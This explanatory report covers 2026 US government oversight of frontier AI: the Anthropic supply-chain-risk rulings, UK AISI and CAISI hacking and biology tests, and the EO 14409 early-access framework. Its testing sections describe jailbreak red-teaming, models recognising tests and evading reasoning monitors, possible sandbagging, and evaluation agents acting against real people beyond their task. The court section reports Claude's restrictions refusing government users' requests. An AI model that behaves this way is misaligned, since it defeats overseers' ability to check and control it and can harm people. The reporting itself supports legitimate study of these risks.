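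The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. Huamani (2026) quotes this passage in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

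As examples of trouble, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that, on the constitutional claims, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more AI regulation. The judges also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

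Lin considered similar incidents and gave them little weight. The one refusal she discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The argument about the operation came down to a question an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a contractor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

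Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

The two rulings are legally compatible because the statutes differ and the Washington judges did not have to defend Trump's order or Hegseth's ban on contractors. They are harder to reconcile on the facts. The majority is probably right that a department that insisted on "all lawful uses" in every AI contract would have dropped a supplier that refused, whatever the supplier said in public. But the department could have dropped Anthropic without calling it a security risk, and Lin better explains why it went further.

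Critics of the Washington ruling focus on how the majority read the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their decision, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns of uncertainty for contractors. Its view is unsurprising given that support, but the worry is reasonable. If a supplier's power to design its own product is enough to make it a risk, almost any software company that argues with the Pentagon could qualify.

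At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it, but Lin's judgment bars the government from enforcing the wider ban. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic has asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear its case. In late November, when that request was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

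### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it published part of the text. Anthropic had wanted prohibitions that would hold whatever the law said. OpenAI's first published terms relied on existing rules. They barred the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control, and the department can change its own policy. After criticism, OpenAI announced an additional sentence prohibiting intentional surveillance of Americans, which was closer to what Anthropic had asked for.

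OpenAI also relied more on engineering. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff, so it could notice and block some kinds of misuse. Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees, which Lin's judgment quotes. He was writing as a competitor on the day his company lost the government's business, but his criticism had some basis, because a filter could not easily distinguish a lawful search of phone records from an unlawful one. By OpenAI's account, it kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which was an odd arrangement for the Pentagon to accept if its main fear was a supplier interfering with its tools.

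### What the dispute did to the briefings

Anthropic treated the affair as a dispute over one contract and kept briefing officials while it sued the government. Lin's August order cites the Mythos briefings, along with the White House's interest in working with the company, as a sign that the government did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. The government offered no evidence to explain the contradiction. The use of the briefings in court may make officials warier of accepting one from a company that another department is fighting.

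Some joint work suffered. In early March the National Nuclear Security Administration, a long-standing partner in Anthropic's model testing, sent the company stop-work orders. Several offices of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, removed Anthropic's products from their systems.

The larger worry is that punishing one supplier will discourage others from speaking candidly. Voluntary briefings are useful only if companies tell officials unwelcome things. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that its model was not reliable enough for a use the Pentagon did not want to rule out, and Michael then counted the company's questions and public statements against it in his memo. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 AI company workers argued that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the risks of AI. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment without any findings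 or process.

Defenders of the Pentagon reply that the military must control its own tools, and that a commander cannot rely on software whose maker might argue about the contract during an operation or train the next version to refuse. They add that voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's majority took much the same view when it left the president and the defence secretary to balance these risks. These concerns are a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Lin said it was free to do and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with, but not for stopping the Federal Housing Finance Agency from using Claude.

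There is little sign so far that companies have stopped talking to officials. Three more developers signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, two months after the designation. But signing an agreement doesn't show how frank a company will be, and in his memo Michael mostly held Anthropic's public statements against it. A cautious company could therefore keep briefing officials in private but publish less.

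## What do government testers do, and what have they found?

Testing gives officials evidence that doesn't depend on how candid a developer is in a briefing. UK AISI has published the most detailed results, which concern hacking, while CAISI keeps much of its work private. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a small, weakly defended simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a better protected network in every run they completed. There is less evidence on biology. A laboratory trial with 153 beginners found that AI models from mid-2025 gave them no clear advantage.

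### How a test works

The developer and the testers first agree on which version of the model the testers will get, how long they can keep it and who will see the results. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. According to NIST, experts from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

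The simplest kind of access is the interface that customers use, which lets testers see what the public will be able to get out of the model and how well the safeguards hold. Testers may also get a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model produced it. Developers can also share internal documents, such as their own test results, which help testers decide where to look. Some developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company.

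Testers often start with tasks that have a known answer. In a capture-the-flag challenge, they hide a short piece of text, the "flag", in a computer system with a weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Marking is easy because the model either succeeds or fails. UK AISI sorts its challenges into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Other tests isolate a single skill. ExploitBench, for example, gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether the model can turn it into a working exploit.

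A real attack takes many such steps in the right order, so testers also build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for the model to attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers record how many steps the model completes as well as whether it finishes, because a model that regularly gets to step 25 is more worrying than one that gets stuck at step 3.

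Specialists also try to defeat the safeguards. The most serious finding is a "universal" jailbreak, which removes most of a model's restrictions at once, whereas a narrow jailbreak works only for a particular kind of request. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and outside organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model in the weeks before its launch in June 2026, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim*, which summarises the company's statement, adds that Anthropic believed a narrow jailbreak had led to the government's order against the model three days after the launch. The testers may have missed that jailbreak despite doing their work well. Anthropic accepts that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

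Finally, the testers report to the developer. If they report early enough, the company can fix a safeguard before release, and the testers can try again. Companies can also keep the successful attacks and rerun them on later models. OpenAI does this to check that GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, resists jailbreaks that testers found earlier.

### What a success rate means

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, and the model finished three times, a success rate of 30%. AI models don't do the same thing every time, so another ten attempts might have produced one success or five.

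Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If every attempt has the same chance of success and doesn't affect the others, the standard error of the rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10), or about 14.5 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, from 2% to 58%. This approximation is unreliable for only ten attempts, and an exact calculation gives 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would have about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and a model with a true rate of 65% would have about the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

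Testers need about four times as many attempts to halve the uncertainty, and each attempt at a large range can be long and expensive. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would still leave an interval of roughly 21% to 40% for the success rate.

The exact success rate may not matter much to an attacker who can try repeatedly. With a 30% chance each time, ten tries would give a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 7%, the chance would be about half. Real attackers may not get ten tries, since a failed attempt can alert the victim, but a low success rate still isn't reassuring by itself.

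The choice of tasks adds another kind of uncertainty, which more attempts at the same tasks can't remove. UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. When UK AISI later compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, a gap within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview's two published scores differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so the comparison is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is more capable.

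### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Before April 2025, no model had completed any of UK AISI's expert-level challenges. A year later, Mythos Preview was solving most of them, and it became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI warned against taking this as a sign that the model is weak with industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

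| Results published (2026) | Model | Range | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
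| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The May results come from a UK AISI post quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The three solutions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

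GPT-5.5 soon followed Anthropic's model to become the second to complete one of the ranges, and UK AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This fits Jack Clark's prediction in April that other companies would have similar systems within months.

UK AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the work takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend, and it cautioned that its curve was an imperfect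 model and not a forecast. The two models' results were also close to 100%, and UK AISI's researchers said the newest models were starting to exceed what their tests could measure, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

It therefore built harder ranges, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. This matters because a model attacking an ordinary range can succeed by finding a route the designers put there. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found routes nobody had intended and compromised the network without human help. The testers had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Zorz's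 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

Irregular, a private testing company, found a similar jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges built on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are probably a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI model. A model that breaks into a simulated network every time won't necessarily be able to break into every real system, but both sets of results show a large improvement.

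### What CAISI has published

CAISI has published less. On 23 July 2026, it and UK AISI released a joint study of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compares the model with others on ExploitBench and gives a 95% confidence interval for each success rate, which makes it easier to judge whether a difference between two models is real.

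Governments have a particular reason to test open-weight models, because once the weights are public, nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards. UK AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and its later measurements showed a smaller gap. It added that the smaller gap did not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

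When CAISI signed its new testing agreements in May, its director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, MeriTalk reported. The centre has since stopped publishing its research. Some secrecy is reasonable, since several of its evaluations covered unreleased products, and a detailed account of how a model attacks a system could help criminals. The classified benchmark that EO 14409 assigned partly to the NSA may also have produced results. But outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies consistently if they see neither the results nor the standard. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*,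 2026).

### What Warner said about classified systems

Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most dramatic claim about a government test of Mythos. He told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and did so "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command.

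Warner was recounting something Rudd had told him, and the NSA has published nothing that confirms it. Rudd did not testify at that hearing. The notice for the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the AI Now Institute.

Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes Warner's remarks at greater length, including the words "thank God it was Anthropic". Warner was using the story to argue that the country needed a law and could not rely on voluntary testing, because the next company with such a model might have a less ethical chief executive. He therefore had no particular reason to go into detail about the technical conditions.

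Mythos was part of an authorised test, but social media users presented the remark as the NSA confirming a breach. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on the test through Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations early access. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026).

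The official claimed less than Warner did. A tester can find a flaw without being able to exploit it, or exploit one without gaining control of the whole system. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out those caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

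Both accounts support the conclusion that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in some highly sensitive government systems. They don't establish how many systems it could have taken over, how much human help it had or whether an outsider could have done the same. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so the testers probably had to give Mythos a starting point that a foreign hacker would have struggled to get. UK AISI's results are less alarming than Warner's statement but more useful as evidence, because UK AISI describes the task and counts the attempts.

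### Biology: expert judgement and a trial with beginners

It is harder to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, but in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work, and testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. They usually start by having specialists test the model's knowledge with questions, judge whether its answers are correct and consider whether the answers would help someone with bad intentions.

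Experts can recognise a dangerous answer that a standard exam would miss. But they may overestimate how much the answer would help a beginner, because they already know how to carry out the instructions. A beginner may not notice that a sample is contaminated, or may ask the wrong question and get a correct but useless answer.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for an eight-week study in a real laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated a reverse genetics workflow, in which scientists start from a genetic sequence and use it to make or alter an organism. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers,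 the filters that catch dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, so both groups started with the same training.

Access to the models made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. This is good evidence that not every beginner with a mid-2025 chatbot could do advanced laboratory work, but the models may still have helped. If the two groups were about equal in size and half of the internet group completed a given task, the AI group would have needed a success rate roughly 16 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

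The trial also doesn't show how much newer models help people with more training. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. That judgement is compatible with the trial, since the model is newer and a company may take precautions before it has proof of harm. Experts can assess a new model in days or weeks, while a trial like this takes months, and developers may have replaced the models by the time the results appear. A sensible system would use expert judgement to make release decisions and occasional trials to check whether the experts tend to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

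### What the tests can miss

Government testers have little time with a model before its release. EO 14409's voluntary framework gives US officials up to a month, and they need some of that time to learn how to get good work out of the model, especially if the version they receive is unfinished, as o1 was. UK AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, in each attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens at that limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with a higher one. A well-funded attacker could use more tokens and keep trying for months after the release, so a score from a short test is best treated as a minimum.

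Simple ranges can also overstate a model's abilities. The Last Ones had no security staff looking for intruders, few of the defensive tools that companies normally use, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real network, an intruder who triggers an alert at step 5 may never get to step 32. For that reason, UK AISI said in April that it could not be sure Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The Zero Energy results weaken that reassurance considerably, although strong security controls are not equivalent to a team that notices an attack and responds.

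The safeguards may also change after the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. These improvements mean that a finding about safeguards can quickly go out of date. A company can fix a weakness the testers found, and an attacker can find a new one after the tests end. Results from testing a model without its safeguards stay valid longer, as long as the model itself doesn't change. Mythos Preview did change, and the version that UK AISI tested in May was more capable than the one it had tested a month earlier.

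Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more such signs than for its predecessor. The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to passages that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Recognising a test is mainly a problem for tests of behaviour, where a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently with a real customer. In a test of ability, a model might deliberately do badly. GPT-6.2 Astra evidently did not do so on Zero Energy, which it solved every time it completed a run, but testers would find a surprisingly low score harder to interpret.

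More realistic tests might be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can also be more dangerous. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that, in a small number of runs of one hacking evaluation, AI agents had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The testers had given the agents that access to match the tools an attacker would have. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, with the agents under closer control than a real attacker's would be.

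## How does the US early-access framework work?

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, EO 14409, invites AI developers to let US officials use their most capable models for up to 30 days before selected outside organisations get them. The order is public, but the framework that fills in the details and the test for deciding which models it covers are secret. In the best-known case so far, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group in June at the government's request and opened it to everyone 13 days later. Some of the best evidence about what has happened since is a list of documents that the White House refused to release.

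### What section 3 provides for

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to develop a test for AI models and design a framework for early access. The departments were the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA), and they had to consult ONCD, the White House science adviser and NIST.

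The test, which the order calls a classified benchmarking process, measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a threshold counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting ONCD, CISA and the science adviser. This wording is ambiguous. It may mean that the director only sets the threshold, but the law firm Ropes & Gray takes it to mean that the director also has the final say on whether a model is covered. The firm considers it notable that this power went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

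Keeping the test secret makes some sense, because developers could train their models on the tasks if they were public, and the tasks might reveal which attacks worry the NSA most. But a developer may not know in advance whether its model will be covered, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray points out that foreign developers have an additional problem, because they would be submitting their models to an American spy agency.

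Whether EO 14409 covers a model depends only on the model's hacking ability. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements with developers, which do not depend on the order.

The framework itself is supposed to let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are still developing is covered;
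- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Government access is subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks or steals the model. Developers have good reason to worry about this, because a copy on a government computer is another copy a spy could steal. The order leaves the terms to the framework. It creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer would have to rely on whatever separate agreement it had signed.

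Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and elsewhere in the order Trump left agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later to impose export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

### What the 30 days come before

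Under the order's wording, the government's 30 days of access come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, and the public release may be weeks later. Ropes & Gray describes this timing correctly, but many summaries don't. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes access for up to 30 days before models are "released", and the summary line of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* refers to previews before models reach the public. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't mention the 30 days.

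The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner too, and simply gets the model before the rest.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model called Heron to the public on 31 March 2027. If the developer followed section 3 and used the full 30 days, its calendar might look like this.

| Date (2027) | Step | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether Heron is covered | Nothing; asking is voluntary |
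| 25 January | The NSA director decides that it is | No deadline for the decision |
| 1 February | Government testers get Heron | Access for up to 30 days before the next step |
| 3 March | Trusted partners get Heron | The developer and the government choose them together |
| 31 March | The public gets Heron | No minimum wait after the partners |

By the public release, the government would have had Heron for 58 days, assuming it kept its access when the partners got theirs. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, government testers would get Heron on 1 March, only two days before the partners. That would be too late to influence which partners got it, or to warn the developer of a serious problem before a few dozen companies had the model.

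The order also leaves some of the timing open. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer five. The NSA presumably needs some access to Heron, or at least detailed test results, to decide whether it is covered, and the order doesn't specify whether that time counts towards the 30 days. The fact sheet makes this less clear by describing a test against which "industry may assess their models", which suggests companies might run it themselves.

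If testers found something alarming on 2 March, they could ask the developer to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to require it. The section also gives the developer no way to appeal a decision by the NSA director that Heron is covered.

### The abandoned May draft

According to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site that summarised press reports, the White House's original draft of the order proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release, three times as long as the final order gives the government. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pushed for 14 days. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly lobbied Trump directly before the White House withdrew the draft. The White House has not confirmed any of this, and the claim that the review would have been mandatory is the least certain.

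A 90-day review of Heron that began on 1 February would have run until 2 May. Leading developers now release new models every few weeks or months, so a model might no longer be at the frontier by the end of a review that long. But 30 days gives testers little time, and is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like the one on biology. The final figure is much closer to what the companies reportedly wanted than to the original draft.

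Officials were still discussing the government's legal authority shortly before Trump signed the order. A government list of withheld records includes a seven-page draft dated 24 May, nine days before he signed the final version. The draft contains a discussion of that authority between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the list by the little-known site Bot Mutiny, reports that the government refused to release the draft.

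### GPT-5.6 and the 13-day preview

The government began to influence releases before the framework was ready. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that ONCD and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The story's only source, who was unnamed, said the officials cited security concerns. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials had reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos in April, but by then Anthropic had already launched that model.

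OpenAI confirmed the request in its announcement the next day. The company said it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government before the launch, and that "at their request" it was starting with a small group of trusted partners. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post on X, because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day, and said the company was working with the government to do so as fast as it could. OpenAI complied but objected to making such restrictions the norm. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes both the announcement and Altman's post.

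Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could just mean that it told officials who they were. Axios's source said the partners were government-approved. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) goes further and says that officials had to approve access case by case.

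The list of withheld records suggests that the government approved which partners got early access. It includes messages to AI labs identifying the partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, but it may concern Anthropic's Mythos 5 instead, since officials were also deciding then who could use that model again. Either way, the government was clearing individual partners five weeks before it finished the framework.

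The Center for American Progress quotes an Axios story from 8 July, which reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

The GPT-5.6 preview matches only part of section 3. It began 24 days after the order was issued, so the government could not have had a full 30 days with the model under the order. OpenAI's announcement describes a briefing but does not mention whether government testers used the model. The bigger difference is that section 3 has no step at which officials clear a model for public release. It presents early access for trusted partners as a way to improve cybersecurity, but the GPT-5.6 partner stage also served as a waiting period until the government agreed to public release.

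Nobody has explained publicly what changed between 26 June and 8 July. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards, partners may have used the time to fix flaws in their software, or officials may have finished their tests and found nothing that justified a longer wait. Without knowing which of these happened, the public cannot judge whether the delay made anyone safer.

It is also unclear how free OpenAI felt to refuse. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models two weeks earlier, and the Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI certainly took note. That seems likely, though Altman mentioned only a request in his post.

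### What the August framework reportedly contains

The departments had until 1 August to complete the framework, and on 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that they had met the deadline. According to 高, ONCD went through the framework at the White House the next day with representatives of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

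The framework's contents are known only through people who attended the meeting or heard about it. The table compares what they told Axios with the published order.

| Subject | Published in the order | Reported about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks |
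| Decisions | The NSA director makes the determination | Officials from several offices take part in the review |
| Version of the model | Not specified | As close as possible to the public release |
| Security | "Appropriate" protections | Secure storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Axios's sources said the framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. If their account is accurate, the framework could cover quite different models from those the order describes. A fixed hacking threshold would cover more and more models as the technology improved, while a state-of-the-art test would cover only the leaders. A smaller company could then release an equally capable model six months later without a review. This may be a sensible use of scarce testers, because by then attackers could get the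 same abilities elsewhere. The framework could also be broader than the order in one respect, since "national security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's benchmark leaves out.

The request for nearly finished models addresses the problem that testers had with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Testing a late version shows more accurately what customers will get, but it also leaves the developer less time to act on the results. In a month, the developer could probably add a filter or restrict some accounts, while retraining the model would be harder.

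Axios doesn't specify whose employees would have limited access during the review. They are probably government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider risk and the logs would show who had used the model.

Excluding open models is the framework's oddest choice for security. Developers can't recall an open model, so a review before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. According to Axios, under the framework, nothing in it may be read as a restriction on open models after release, either. There are practical reasons for the exclusion. The best open models come from China, and their developers are unlikely to give them to the NSA. Nvidia, which took part in the meeting, has also lobbied hard for open models. The administration later considered extending the framework to them, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

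高 reported that the White House had not put any one department or official fully in charge, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together. Companies at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

### Who has seen it

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that they sent edits in late July. Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that AI companies, including those three, had not yet seen the details. These reports could all be true if the three companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

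Semafor noted that companies outside the meeting might have to decide whether to join a programme whose terms they hadn't read, and smaller AI labs complained to Fortune about the secrecy. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment on the framework, and Britain didn't respond.

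The White House official who announced that the framework was complete also defended keeping it private, telling Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark, but it requires neither secrecy nor publication for the framework.

Congress was told little more. Just before the August meeting, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to judge models and why it had imposed export controls on Anthropic. They wanted "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates from the White House", and offered to work on legislation. Criticism has since come from both parties. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter, first reported by Semafor, calling for publication. In October, Senators Maria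 Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy made its 7 August request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sent the request to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and sued all four on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the records would lose much of their value within weeks, because each new model goes through the review under rules that outsiders cannot examine.

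Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark but not the procedures for access and for choosing partners. The group requested only those procedures, the names of the participants and the legal basis. By the time the group sued, only ONCD had addressed the substance of the requests, replying that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

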